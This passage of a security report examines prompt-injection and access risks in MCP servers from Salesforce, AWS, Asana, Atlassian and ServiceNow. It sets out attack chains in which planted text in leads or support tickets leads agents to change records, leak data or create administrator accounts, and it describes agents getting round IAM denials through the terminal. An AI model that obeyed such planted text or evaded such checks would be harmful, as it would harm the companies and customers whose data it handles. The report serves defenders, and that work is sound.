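When an agent edits a record, the audit trail shows the name of the employee who connected the agent. Belmont presents this as accountability, but the entry alone looks the same as one for an edit the employee made by hand. An investigator could blame a salesperson for a change the agent made because of text an outsider wrote.

Salesforce's event logs contain more detail. In the "API Total Usage" log, the API_CLIENT_CATEGORY column has the value SALESFORCE_HOSTED_MCP for every call through these servers. The log also gives the user, the kinds of record involved, the time, the network address and whether the call failed. An investigator who knows to check this second log can therefore match a suspicious edit to an agent's call. Salesforce also recommends registering each AI application separately, which helps to distinguish Claude's calls from ChatGPT's.

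These fields show that an agent made the call, but not why. The investigator would need the conversation, which the AI application holds, to find out whether the employee asked for the change or the agent took the instruction from a record. Before connecting an AI application, companies that want to investigate injections should check how long it keeps its conversation history.

### An invented example: a message in a sales lead

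Dana, an invented salesperson, works for a company whose website has a contact form. Each submission becomes a lead, a record of a possible customer, with the visitor's message in a text field. An attacker submits the form with a message telling any AI that reads it to find the contacts at the company's largest customers and replace their email addresses with one the attacker controls. The next morning, Dana asks her AI assistant to summarise the new leads.

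With sobject-reads, the assistant queries the leads and the attacker's message enters the model's input. The model may well ignore the message. If it follows the instructions, it can look up every contact Dana is allowed to see, but it has no tool to edit them. The attacker could instead write a message telling the model to collect the contacts' details, but these would appear in Dana's chat, where the attacker can't read them.

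They could still leave through another connection. Salesforce's *Claudeforce* (2026) advertises that Claude can reach Salesforce, Slack and email and act on what it finds. In a demonstration in ApexHours' *Salesforce Headless 360 Hands-On*, an assistant connected to Salesforce, Gmail and a calendar assesses leads. If Dana's assistant can send email, the read-only server supplies the hostile text and the private data, and the email tool sends the data out. Belmont recommends the read-only server as "risk-free", which is true only in the sense that it can't change Salesforce data.

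With sobject-all, the assistant has five more tools, which create, update and delete records. The original message can then work as written if Dana has permission to edit the contacts. The next quote a colleague sends to one of those customers would go to the attacker, even if Dana's assistant has no email tool.

| What the message asks for | With sobject-reads | With sobject-all |
|---|---|---|
| Rank this lead first in the summary | Possible | Possible |
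| Show other customers' details in the chat | Possible, if Dana may see them | Possible, if Dana may see them |
| Send those details out | Needs another tool, such as email | Needs another tool, or a changed address that colleagues later use |
| Change a customer's email address | Impossible | Possible, if Dana may edit it |
| Delete a deal | Impossible | Possible, if Dana may delete it |

Deletion may be the easiest of these to repair. Salesforce's *SObject All MCP Server* states that deleted records stay in a Recycle Bin for up to 15 days, although a person has to restore them because agents have no tool for it. The Recycle Bin doesn't keep the old values of edited fields, and nobody may notice a changed email address for weeks. Salesforce's *SObject Mutations* recommends its server as a middle ground without the risk of accidental deletion, but that server would still let the attacker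 change the addresses.

Dana's company could ask for her approval before each change. The delete tools are labelled destructive and include a written instruction to confirm with the user, but Salesforce calls such labels "hints, not enforcement", and some AI applications ignore them. On the page for sobject-all, Salesforce also refers to trusting users "to prompt appropriately", but Dana's prompt was appropriate and the harmful instruction came from the lead.

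A custom server would suit Dana's task better. It could have one saved query that returns new leads and one Flow that creates a follow-up task for her. Salesforce's *Flows* notes that a Flow can also send emails and call outside services, so the company would have to check that this one does neither. The attacker's message might still produce a misleading summary or a pointless task, but no tool on the server could fetch or edit other customers' contacts. Dana could no longer ask the assistant about existing customers in the same session, but she could use sobject-reads in a separate session with no email or other outgoing tool connected.

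## How AWS put 15,000 operations behind one tool

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, storage and databases, and many companies run their websites and internal systems on it. Its MCP server gives agents a tool named `call_aws`, which covers more than 15,000 API operations, from reading a log to deleting a database. Salesforce's Dispatch tool has a similar design but covers far fewer operations. AWS also lets a company give an employee's agent fewer permissions than the employee, which Salesforce's hosted servers don't allow.

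AWS previewed the server at its re:Invent conference in 2025. AWS (2026) announced on 6 May that the server was generally available. Customers pay only for the resources their agents use.

### What the tools do

To use `call_aws`, an agent writes a command like those developers type into AWS's command-line program. The server turns the command into an API request and runs it under the user's credentials. AWS advertises access to all of its 300-plus services this way, though its technical documentation, *Understanding the MCP Server tools*, says only that the tool covers "most of" the 15,000 operations.

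A second tool, `run_script`, runs a short Python program that the agent has written. An agent checking the settings of 200 buckets, the containers where AWS's S3 storage service keeps files, would have to make at least 200 calls with `call_aws` and read each reply. A script can loop through the buckets on AWS's side and return only the ones with a problem.

The script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the network or the developer's own files. AWS notes that the sandbox inherits the user's permissions, so it protects the developer's laptop much better than it protects the company's AWS account. The same loop could empty all 200 buckets if the user has permission to do so. The script can't post data to an attacker's website, but it can still call AWS, so it could copy data to a bucket the attacker owns. To prevent this, a company has to restrict which buckets its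 credentials can write to.

Scripts also weaken two ordinary safeguards, human approval and rate limits. A person who approves each call has to read a program to know what they are approving. AWS limits each account to three requests per second in a region, according to its user guide (2026), but the limit applies to requests to the MCP server, so a script that makes hundreds of API calls would apparently count as one request.

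### Why vendors prefer a few general tools

Like Salesforce, AWS wanted to keep thousands of tool descriptions out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. If AWS published each of the 15,000 operations as a separate tool, with a description of only 100 tokens (word fragments), the list would fill 1.5 million tokens before the user asked for anything. The model would then have to choose among thousands of similar entries. AWS argues that a short list also reduces hallucination, though it gives no measurements.

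With a general tool, the agent looks up an operation only when it needs one. In the launch post, Sébastien Stormacq of AWS demonstrated this by asking Claude Opus 4.6 how to store embeddings (lists of numbers that AI systems use to compare texts) on S3. The model gave five workable answers but left out S3 Vectors, which AWS had launched after the model's training data ended. Once Stormacq connected the MCP server, the agent searched the current documentation and recommended S3 Vectors.

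This helps developers, but it also removes an accidental limit on agents. A model used to be unlikely to call an operation that was missing from its training data. With documentation search and `call_aws`, it can find and run an operation released only days earlier.

### Why counting tools misleads

A security team that lists its agents' tools will find a single entry for `call_aws`, which is hard to classify because the tool can read a log in one call and delete a database in the next. The number of tools on the server doesn't show how much agents can do either. AWS's user guide from the spring describes eleven tools, and the current documentation describes nine. The two that AWS dropped only suggested commands and documentation pages, so agents can still do as much as before.

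At the start of this report, the invented company's original agent had 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible paths, each combining a tool that reads outsiders' text, one that reads private data, and one that sends or changes things. Adding `call_aws` raises the count to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36, because it belongs in all three groups. It can read server logs, which often contain text that website visitors typed, as well as private databases, and it can change or copy almost anything. Even 36 understates the risk, since a path that ends in `call_aws` could end in any of thousands of operations.

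The set of operations also grows, because AWS promises to support new APIs through the server within days of their launch. Whether an agent can use them depends on how the company has written its permissions. AWS gives users no permissions by default, so a policy that names only `s3:GetObject`, the permission to read a file, doesn't cover new operations. A policy that allows `s3:*` covers every S3 operation, including future ones, and an administrator's policy usually covers every service. AWS warns that developers often connect agents with their own administrator credentials. Those agents can do more each time AWS adds an operation, even if the customer changes nothing.

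A change by AWS can also cancel a customer's restriction. During the preview, an agent's user needed a permission named `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, and a company could block the server by denying it. AWS has since simplified the system and now tells customers that rules naming this permission have no effect. A company that blocked the server this way and hasn't updated its rules is no longer blocking it, although its agents still can't exceed their users' permissions.

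An inventory for this kind of server therefore has to list, for each set of credentials an agent can use, which operations the policies allow and on which resources. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use every permission it holds, whatever its intended task.

### Google's separate servers

Google, by contrast, publishes its services separately through the managed MCP servers it announced in December 2025. A company can connect its analysts' agents to the BigQuery database service without also giving them a tool for managing virtual machines. It can then learn something about what the agents can do from its list of connected servers, and a new Google service doesn't become reachable through the BigQuery connection.

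Separating tools by service does not necessarily separate the operations within a service. A database server may still have one tool that runs any query, so the same tool can read a table or erase it. An agent that works across many services also needs many connections, which brings back the long tool lists that AWS wanted to avoid.

AWS also lists separate managed servers for EKS and ECS, which run software in containers, and for SageMaker, its machine-learning service. A company can use these for narrow jobs and block the general server, because AWS's permission system can distinguish between the servers.

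### How AWS checks a call

AWS manages permissions through Identity and Access Management (IAM). An IAM policy is a list of statements that each allow or deny certain operations on certain resources, sometimes under a condition. If one statement allows a request and another denies it, AWS denies the request.

A small program on the developer's machine signs the agent's request with the developer's credentials. The MCP server verifies the signature, attaches two labels (AWS calls them condition keys), and forwards the request to the service that will carry it out, such as S3. That service then checks the request against the company's policies, which can refer to the labels.

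The first key, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, is true for any request that came through an AWS-managed MCP server. The second, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, identifies the server, with a value such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the general server or `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the EKS one. AWS attaches both keys itself, so a caller can't forge them. A similarly named key, `aws:IsMcpServiceAction`, doesn't apply to the calls an MCP server makes to other services, so a rule based on it wouldn't restrict what `call_aws` does in S3.

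Companies can also run MCP servers themselves, including open-source ones from AWS, but those servers don't attach the keys. The company has to change the server's code to add tags to its sessions, and then trust that nobody tampers with that code.

An organisation can apply a rule across many accounts with a service control policy, which sets the maximum permissions for everyone in those accounts. AWS has published one that blocks its managed MCP servers by denying all operations when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. Service control policies don't cover the organisation's management account, so agents there need separate rules.

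### A worked policy: the person may change files, the agent may only read

Ines, an invented engineer, looks after a bucket of reports. She needs to add, replace and delete files, but her company wants her coding agent only to list and read them. This policy, attached to the role she uses, does both:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "InesMayReadAndChange",
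      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject",
        "s3:PutObject", "s3:DeleteObject"
      ],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports",
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Sid": "HerAgentMayOnlyRead",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "NotAction": ["s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}}
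    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets Ines list, read, write and delete files in the bucket. The second applies only to requests that come through a managed MCP server, and it denies every operation except the two listed under `NotAction`. When Ines deletes a file herself, the request doesn't have the key, so only the first statement applies and the deletion succeeds. When her agent tries to delete a file with `call_aws`, both statements apply and the denial overrides the permission.

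AWS's examples mostly deny a list of dangerous operations, such as `s3:DeleteObject`. If Ines had the first statement and a denial of that kind, her agent couldn't delete a report but could overwrite it with an empty file, because overwriting uses `s3:PutObject`. A list of denials also doesn't cover operations that AWS adds later. With `NotAction`, the agent can't use a new operation until someone lists it as an exception. The drawback is that the company has to list everything the agent legitimately needs. If the reports are encrypted with a key that the company manages, for example, the list may also have to include `kms:Decrypt`.

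Policy conditions are easy to get wrong. In March 2026, AWS published an example policy intended to make agents use the EKS server for EKS work. It denied any request whose `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` value differed from the EKS server's. A person's direct request has no value for this key, and IAM treats a missing value as different, so the policy would have blocked people too. AWS's later version adds a check that the request came through an MCP server. Ines's company should test its policy by making each request both directly and through an MCP server before relying on it.

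### Calls outside the MCP route

The keys identify the route a request took, but a coding agent can often bypass the MCP server by running commands with the AWS credentials stored on the developer's machine. If Ines's agent runs the delete command in a terminal, the request goes straight to S3 without the key, and IAM treats it as Ines's own.

| Request | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a report | Ines, directly | Allowed |
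| Delete a report | Ines, directly | Allowed |
| Read a report | Agent, through `call_aws` | Allowed |
| Delete a report | Agent, through `call_aws` | Denied |
| Delete a report | Agent, through a terminal with Ines's credentials | Allowed |

AWS acknowledges this gap in its security guidance but is less careful on its product page. There, it describes an agent that deletes a production database table because its name matches a pattern, and promises that with the toolkit, IAM keeps the agent read-only in production. That holds for calls through the server, or for any call if the credentials themselves are read-only.

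An agent can switch from the MCP server to the command line without hostile instructions. Coding agents often respond to an error by trying another method, and AWS's skills include instructions for both routes. After a denial from `call_aws`, an agent might reasonably try the terminal next. At PocketOS, an agent used a stored token to make a destructive call to a provider other than AWS.

The more reliable control is a separate role for the agent that has no permission to delete anything. IAM denies the deletion by either route. The company can add a permissions boundary, which limits what the role can do even if someone later attaches a broader policy. However, this works only if the agent can't find Ines's credentials on the machine. If it can, the company has to take away the agent's terminal or run the agent somewhere else.

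A newer way to sign in can help with this. Since 9 July 2026, users have been able to connect through a browser with OAuth, according to Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026). AWS explains that the application receives a token containing encrypted AWS credentials that it can't read. If the developer keeps no other AWS credentials on the machine, an agent with a terminal has no readable ones to use there. Access tokens last an hour, and the application can renew them for up to 12 hours, compared with Salesforce's default of a year. Cutting off an agent can still take time because tokens already issued work until they expire. In an emergency, AWS recommends a policy that denies all requests from the affected sign-in session.

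Another recent feature, which OAuth doesn't support, lets an agent work in several AWS accounts in one session. Since June, a developer who signs in with stored credentials can give the agent several profiles, each with its own account or role, and the agent names one on each command. The command goes to the account for that profile, but the model chooses the profile, so an agent cleaning up a test account could name the production profile by mistake. AWS (2026) nevertheless claims that there is "no risk of commands reaching the wrong account". The agent can also now do anything that any of the profiles permits. Leaving the production profile out of the session, or making it read-only, would prevent the worst of these errors.

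### What a read-only agent can still expose

Read access is safer than write access, but it can lead to the same damage in two steps. Developers sometimes leave passwords in configuration files, and logs can record access tokens. An agent might read a database password from an S3 file, and that password works outside IAM. If an injected instruction then makes the agent send the password to an attacker through another tool, the attacker can log in to the database and change it.

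"Read-only" is also a broad category on a platform with 300 services. AWS offers a ready-made policy named ReadOnlyAccess, which suits an agent that has to diagnose faults across a whole account. Ines's agent needs only two operations on one bucket. Her policy limits it to those, because the denial blocks every other operation and the permission names the bucket. But if another policy on her role let her read other buckets, the agent could read them too, since the denial exempts `s3:GetObject` on every bucket. To prevent this, a company has to add a second denial that covers all other buckets.

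### What the metrics and logs record

Until March 2026, customers couldn't monitor the changes that agents made through the server, as AWS (2026) acknowledged when it added metrics. The server now reports to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, under the heading `AWS-MCP`, separately from people's direct calls. AWS breaks these metrics down only by tool name, so a thousand log searches and a thousand deletions would both appear as a thousand uses of `aws___call_aws`. A sudden rise in errors may mean that an agent keeps being denied access, but the metrics don't show what it was trying to do.

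That information is in CloudTrail, AWS's log of API activity. An entry for a tool call includes a copy of the request, according to AWS, and the entry for the resulting operation has `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` in its `invokedBy` field. An investigator can therefore separate the agent's calls from Ines's own. At Salesforce, this requires a second log. AWS's security guidance says that calls through the MCP server count as data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer switches on logging for them, although AWS's launch post describes CloudTrail as a complete record. After an incident, a company that hasn't done so may have only a count of tool calls, with no list of what they did.

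If the agent used the terminal, even a full log can be misleading, because the entry would show Ines's role without `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` and look like a command she had typed. If the agent had its own role, the entry would at least show that role instead of hers.

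## The Asana data exposure and the Atlassian support-ticket attack

Salesforce and AWS both check an agent's calls against a user's permissions. This protects a customer only if the vendor's check works and the user wanted the call. Two makers of work-management software had problems that showed these limits in mid-2025, soon after they launched MCP servers. Asana's server had a bug that could show one customer's data to another. Atlassian's server worked as designed, but researchers demonstrated that an outsider could file a support ticket with hidden instructions that an employee's agent would carry out.

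### What happened at Asana

Companies use Asana to assign tasks and track projects. On 1 May 2025, Asana released an MCP server that let employees ask an AI assistant for information such as their unfinished tasks due that week. Customers had to opt in, and Asana called the server an "experimental beta tool", the trade magazine CSO reported.

Asana found the bug on 4 June and took the server offline. It later told customers, in a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), that information from one organisation's account could have become visible to users of the server at other organisations. Asana said this was not the result of a hack, and UpGuard knew of no sign that attackers had exploited the bug or that anyone had seen another company's data.

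Customers learned of the problem on 16 June. Until then, Asana's status page had described the outage as maintenance, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). Service returned on 17 June, but Asana had reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually.

Taking the server down stopped further exposure, and UpGuard praised Asana's openness. But for twelve days customers didn't know that their assistants might have fetched another company's data. Asana then asked them to review what they had accessed and delete anything that wasn't theirs. Such data is harder to spot in an assistant's output than on Asana's website, where another company's project would look out of place. An assistant's summary might reduce that project to a single line with no company name, and an employee might already have pasted it into a report.

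Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the bug affected about 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana notified every customer with a user who had used the server, so the figure is best understood as a count of those customers, not of confirmed leaks. Data may have been exposed for up to 34 days if the bug was there from the launch, as UpGuard believes, but the evidence doesn't establish that the platform was "leaking data for a month", as TechRadar wrote.

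### How a new interface can miss an old check

Asana's public incident report gave no details of the coding error, as Jessica Lyons noted in The Register. An editor at the security training organisation SANS attributed it to "incomplete access control enforcement". That term covers several common mistakes that vendors can make when they build a new interface to existing data.

Each customer of a shared online service is a tenant, with its own separate area. The separation often exists only in software. The vendor may keep all its customers' tasks in one database table, label each row with its owner, and add a condition to every query. Suppose an employee of Alder, an invented company, asks for the tasks in its "Product launch" project:

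```sql
SELECT title, notes FROM tasks
WHERE project = 'Product launch'
  AND tenant = 'alder';
```

Without the last line, the database returns the tasks of every customer that has a project called "Product launch", because the vendor's server is allowed to read all the rows. Like the Tymshare compiler, the server has authority over everyone's data while it works for one user.

On the vendor's website, shared code may add the last line automatically, using the company the person signed in to. The developers of an MCP server could lose that protection in several ways:

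- They write new queries that bypass the shared code, and forget the condition in one of them.
- They let the model fill in the tenant as an input, and don't check it against the user's sign-in.
- They save answers for reuse but file them under the question alone. When someone at another company, Birch, asks about its own "Product launch" project, the server returns Alder's saved answer.

Most official servers only pass requests to an existing API. The API's access checks still work if the server also passes on the user's credentials. But if it uses one powerful credential for all customers, the API will approve requests for any customer's data.

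Vendors can guard against these mistakes by enforcing the tenant condition in the database, so that new code can't leave it out. They can also create two test customers, sign in as one, and try to fetch the other's records through every tool. Asking the same question from both accounts in quick succession would catch the saved-answer mistake, which a test with one customer would miss.

MCP can carry a token that identifies the user, but the vendor's code decides which rows that user receives, and an ordinary API could have the same bug. Kellman Meghu, a security architect, told CSO that MCP's designers had neglected access control, but that doesn't explain the bug well. His advice to limit the data that MCP servers can reach and to audit who has used them is still sound.

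### What Asana changed

Asana released a second version of the server in February 2026 and scheduled the first for shutdown on 11 May. Users now choose one workspace when they connect, and the agent can't reach any other in that session. According to Asana's *V2 MCP server now generally available!*, this saves models from looking up the workspace repeatedly. An Asana employee also mentioned "the desire to create a security boundary". The server can check every record it returns against the chosen workspace, though Asana presented the change as a response to feedback on the beta and didn't connect it to the 2025 bug. The new version is harder to use for people who work across companies, and one user with dozens of workspaces complained that he could no longer use it comfortably.

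Asana also cut the number of tools by more than half and, like Salesforce, stopped MCP tokens from working on its ordinary API. However, the MCP tokens have no scopes, so every authorisation covers all the tools, including any Asana adds later, within the user's own permissions. A customer who wants a read-only agent has to restrict it in the AI application or reduce the user's access in Asana.

### The Atlassian demonstration

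Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track work; Confluence, where they keep shared documents; and Jira Service Management, a help desk that accepts tickets from outsiders. It launched its MCP server in May 2025. On 19 June, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), researchers at the security company Cato Networks, demonstrated an attack on this set-up in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They reported no real victims.

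The attack has four steps:

1. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI model.
2. A support engineer asks an assistant connected to Atlassian's MCP server to process the ticket.
3. The model follows the planted instructions and collects internal data that the engineer may see but the outsider may not.
4. It writes the data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

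The attacker never connects to the MCP server. Every call comes from the engineer's assistant and stays within the engineer's permissions, so Atlassian's access checks allow it. In the invented Salesforce example, a read-only assistant could display private data to Dana but needed another tool to send it to the attacker. In Cato's attack, the assistant reads the instructions from the ticket and the attacker gets the data through the same ticket, so the attacker doesn't need a second product.

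The agent can reach only what the engineer can, which may include other customers' tickets, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* overstates the result when it describes the attacker as gaining "full access". Cato used a Claude Sonnet model from mid-2025 and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the chain can work but not how often it would. Cato also found many companies' service portals with a simple web search. Those companies accept tickets from strangers, though their staff may not have connected any agents.

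Cato described a second attack but did not demonstrate it. An attacker who has taken over a business partner's email account files a feature request containing hidden instructions. When a product manager uses an agent to reply, the instructions make it comment on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake documentation page. A colleague later clicks the link, and malware infects their computer. The malware would have to get past the computer's own defences, which are separate from MCP. The earlier steps need only an agent that can add comments, and colleagues would have little reason to distrust a comment from the product manager's account.

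### Why tickets and other records carry injections well

Support staff have to read text that strangers send to the help desk. An attacker doesn't need to know who will open a ticket, or when. Blocking unknown senders would not stop Cato's second attack, because the request comes from a real partner's account.

Planted instructions can also move between records. A support engineer might paste a customer's complaint containing them into an internal bug report, where a developer's agent would read them under a colleague's name. A filter that treats only outsiders' tickets as untrusted would miss them.

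In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published an attack on the coding agent Cursor that used planted text arriving through a Jira MCP connection. Snyk (2025), another security company, analysed it as one case of a wider pattern that closely resembles Willison's lethal trifecta. Such an attack is more dangerous against a coding agent than against a help-desk assistant, because coding agents can often run commands and read files on a developer's machine.

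Atlassian's own assistant, Rovo, had a similar weakness. According to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, planted text could make Rovo send out Jira tickets and Confluence documents without anyone's approval. The attack used Rovo's tool for fetching web addresses and worked even when an organisation had turned web search off.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a different flaw in the same assistant. When a signed-in employee clicked a malicious link, Rovo ran the attacker's instructions from the link with the employee's access. Atlassian fixed this on 8 July 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). For the attack through planted text, the outlet pointed customers to limits on which apps and groups can use Rovo. Atlassian can stop Rovo from running instructions in links without making it less useful, but it can't stop Rovo from reading tickets and documents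 because customers want it for that purpose.

### Atlassian's response and present controls

In June 2025, Willison could not tell whether Atlassian had issued a fix in response to Cato, and he doubted that Atlassian could do much while one server could read private data, take in text from outsiders and post public replies. In an undated note to customers that doesn't mention Cato, Atlassian calls the use of MCP applications "a customer-elected action". It warns of prompt injection and recommends minimal access, human review before any change, vetted tools and logging.

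This advice is reasonable, but it leaves most of the work to customers. The default settings also make it easy for an employee to connect before an administrator has considered the risk. Atlassian automatically allows connections from a list of AI partners, and an administrator can block the whole list but not individual partners on it.

The server has since gained more useful controls. Atlassian's *Supported tools*, updated in November 2026, describes permission groups for the tools, which administrators can grant or revoke. Jira has separate groups for reading, searching, writing, deleting and managing, each with its own OAuth scope. Deleting and managing are off by default. Those defaults would not stop Cato's attack, which only needs to read, search and add a comment, but revoking the `write_jira` group would remove the comment tool.

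A company that does this also has to check the groups for other products. For example, the Confluence writing group can give a page a public link, and the Loom group can make a recording public on Loom, Atlassian's video service. An injected agent could use either to expose data without touching Jira.

Atlassian's server, like Salesforce's, lets agents search for less common tools when they need them. It runs those tools through `executeRead`, `executeWrite` or `executeDestructive`, depending on the risk. A company can therefore let an AI application read freely but require a person to confirm before it writes or deletes. The rule also has to name the everyday tools for adding comments and editing issues, because agents call those directly. Confirmation happens on the agent's side, so the application must be able to pause, and most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied could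 not.

Other settings control which AI applications may connect and from which network addresses. They would have done little against Cato's attack if the engineer was using an approved assistant from the office. Atlassian also offers a policy that stops employees' agents from reading other organisations' Atlassian sites. This could help a company whose engineers also work on partners' sites, because an injected ticket could no longer make their agents collect data there. The server enforces the policy whichever AI application the employee uses.

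### What customers could have done

| Customer's measure | Asana's bug | Cato's attack on Atlassian |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the product's permission settings | Could not repair the failed check | Limits what the agent can reach |
| Connect fewer users | Less data at risk | Fewer agents that might read the ticket, but one is enough |
| Separate outside tickets from internal data and writing | No effect on the bug | Breaks the chain |
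| Require approval for writing | No effect | Works if the person reads the text before approving |
| Keep detailed logs | Helps to find data that belongs to others | Helps to find what the agent posted |

Customers could not have fixed Asana's bug by changing their account settings, because the fault was in Asana's code, but connecting fewer people would have limited the damage. Asana's notice tied the exposure to the "MCP user's permissions", which probably means that any data a connected employee could see was at risk. If so, a customer that tried the beta with a few people on one project risked much less than one that connected a manager with access to everything.

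Administrators need a way to enforce such a limit. Asana lets customers on its Enterprise+ and Legacy Enterprise plans allow or block AI applications themselves. Customers on other plans had to ask Asana's support team to block the beta server.

A company using Atlassian's server could have given the two jobs to separate agents. The first would read outsiders' tickets and draft replies for the engineer to check and send. It would have no access to internal records and no tool for posting, so if it followed the planted instructions, it couldn't collect internal data or post it. The second would search and edit internal issues but never open outsiders' tickets. However, the ticket agent also couldn't check whether colleagues already knew about a customer's problem, which is one of the main reasons to connect an agent to Jira. The company could let it search published help articles instead.

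This separation has to cover text that staff copy from tickets into internal issues. An instruction copied this way could still make the internal agent damage records, even if the agent can't send anything to the attacker.

Companies that want one agent for both jobs have to control what it writes. Waizel and colleagues recommend a rule, which Cato's own product can enforce, that blocks or flags every call to create, add or edit something. Blocking all such calls would also stop much of the routine work that companies want from the agent. Willison makes a narrower proposal, that a person should confirm any reply an attacker could see. This would interrupt the attack Cato demonstrated, but not the one with the fake documentation page, where the agent writes only to internal issues and the attacker never has to read a reply.

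## The ServiceNow flaw that let outsiders run AI agents

A flaw in ServiceNow, which companies use to handle IT support and HR requests, let an outsider start a company's AI agents directly. The attacker needed only the email address of someone with an account, not a password. In Cato's attack on Atlassian, by contrast, the outsider had to wait for an employee's agent to open a ticket.

Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, which sells security for online business software, reported the flaw (catalogued publicly as CVE-2025-12420) on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it within a week, and AppOmni published the details in January 2026 under the name BodySnatcher. *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) reports that ServiceNow knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. The case is useful beyond ServiceNow because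 Costello judged separately how much damage the flaw could do with and without the agents.

### From a chatbot with fixed workflows to agents

ServiceNow's Virtual Agent began as an ordinary chatbot. It works out what a message is about and starts a matching "topic", a workflow that a developer has laid out in advance, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees can phrase a request however they like, but the chatbot can only do what the developer included.

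Many employees would rather ask questions in Slack or Microsoft Teams, so ServiceNow offers an API that connects the chatbot to other chat programs. According to ServiceNow's *Exploring Virtual Agent API*, the other program sends the employee's message to ServiceNow, which authenticates the request and passes it to the chatbot. ServiceNow then sends the answer to an address set up for that program.

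ServiceNow has to establish which program sent a message and which employee wrote it. The program can prove its identity with a fixed secret, much like a password. To identify the employee, ServiceNow can link accounts automatically. *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* explains that ServiceNow matches Slack and Teams users to its own users by email address. This is reasonable as long as the secret stays private, because Slack has already signed the employee in and ServiceNow relies on that check. If a stranger can pose as Slack, a matching email address no longer shows that the employee wrote the message.

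ServiceNow later extended this API to AI agents. Its Now Assist AI Agents application, which customers use to build and run agents, added connections that let other companies' agents send work to ServiceNow's own. These connections support Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google and its partners launched in April 2025, according to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*. An agent uses MCP to call a tool and A2A to give a task to another agent, which works out how to do it.

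Some of this code reached customers before the feature's general release. A reply on 21 October 2025 in the ServiceNow community thread *Does ServiceNow Support A2A yet?* (2025) gave December as the date for that release. Costello reported the flaw two days later, so a customer could have been exposed through the feature before it was generally available.

### How the chain worked

The new connections came with the same secret in every customer's system. Anyone who learned it could send messages to the chatbot API of any company where those connections were active. The connections also linked a sender to a user account by email address alone, with no second check such as a code from the user's phone. An attacker could therefore message the chatbot as any employee whose address they knew, including an administrator, and ServiceNow treated the messages as that employee's requests. Single sign-on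 didn't prevent this, because the attacker never went through the sign-in page.

ServiceNow's A2A interface required a login, but it only converted requests into the chatbot's format and put them in the chatbot's queue. Costello worked out the format and found that he could send an equivalent message through the older API, where the shared secret was enough. His message called a hidden topic that started agents, which customers couldn't open in ServiceNow's design tool. The topic could start any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even where no administrator had deployed it, which was generally thought to be impossible.

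Costello used the Record Management agent, one of several examples that ServiceNow installed with the application. It could create records in any table, including those that store user accounts and their roles. Posing as an administrator, Costello told the agent to create a user and give it the administrator role. He then set the new user's password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in with full control.

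The agent asked for confirmation before each change because ServiceNow had set its tool to "supervised" mode. But it asked in the same conversation where it had received the task. Costello couldn't see the question because replies went to an address he didn't control, but he could still send an approval. Supervision works against an impostor only if the question reaches the real administrator by another route and the agent waits for an answer from there.

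The flaw put customers with affected versions of the AI agents application at risk, although Costello told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because they all had this agent by default. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, quotes Costello's estimate that nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers used the affected applications. The estimate covers only AppOmni's customers, but it suggests that many very large companies were exposed.

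### What the agents added

AppOmni considered the shared secret and the weak identity check a "relatively minimal" risk on their own. In the worst use it described, an attacker would send IT support staff a message that appeared to come from a trusted colleague, perhaps asking them to create an account for a contractor. Even this had limited value, because the attacker couldn't read the staff's replies.

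| | Identity flaw alone | With agents behind the same API |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the attacker could impersonate | Anyone with an account and a known email address | The same people |
| What the attacker could start | Fixed workflows, or in some companies a chat with support staff | Any active agent the impersonated user could run |
| Could the attacker read the replies? | No | No, but the agent could finish the task without them |
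| Worst result AppOmni described | A convincing phishing message | A new administrator account |

The agent also overcame the problem of the missing replies. Giving a new user a role requires the reference number that ServiceNow generates when it creates the account, and an attacker who couldn't read replies couldn't learn it. Costello asked for the account and the role in one request, and the agent carried the number from the first job to the second. With fixed workflows, he would have needed one that happened to do both.

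AppOmni's comparison is weakened by the fact that it covers two stages of one attack. The flawed connections arrived with the agents application, so companies may never have had the identity flaw without agents behind it. The risk from the identity flaw alone also depended on each company's topics. If a company had built one that changed the bank account for an employee's salary, impersonation would have been serious without any agent. But a developer had to choose to build that topic, whereas the Record Management agent could create an administrator without anyone having designed a workflow for it.

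A company that reviewed the chatbot API before ServiceNow put agents behind it would have found fixed workflows and could reasonably have rated the API low risk. Adding the agents made that rating wrong, even if the company hadn't changed any of its own settings.

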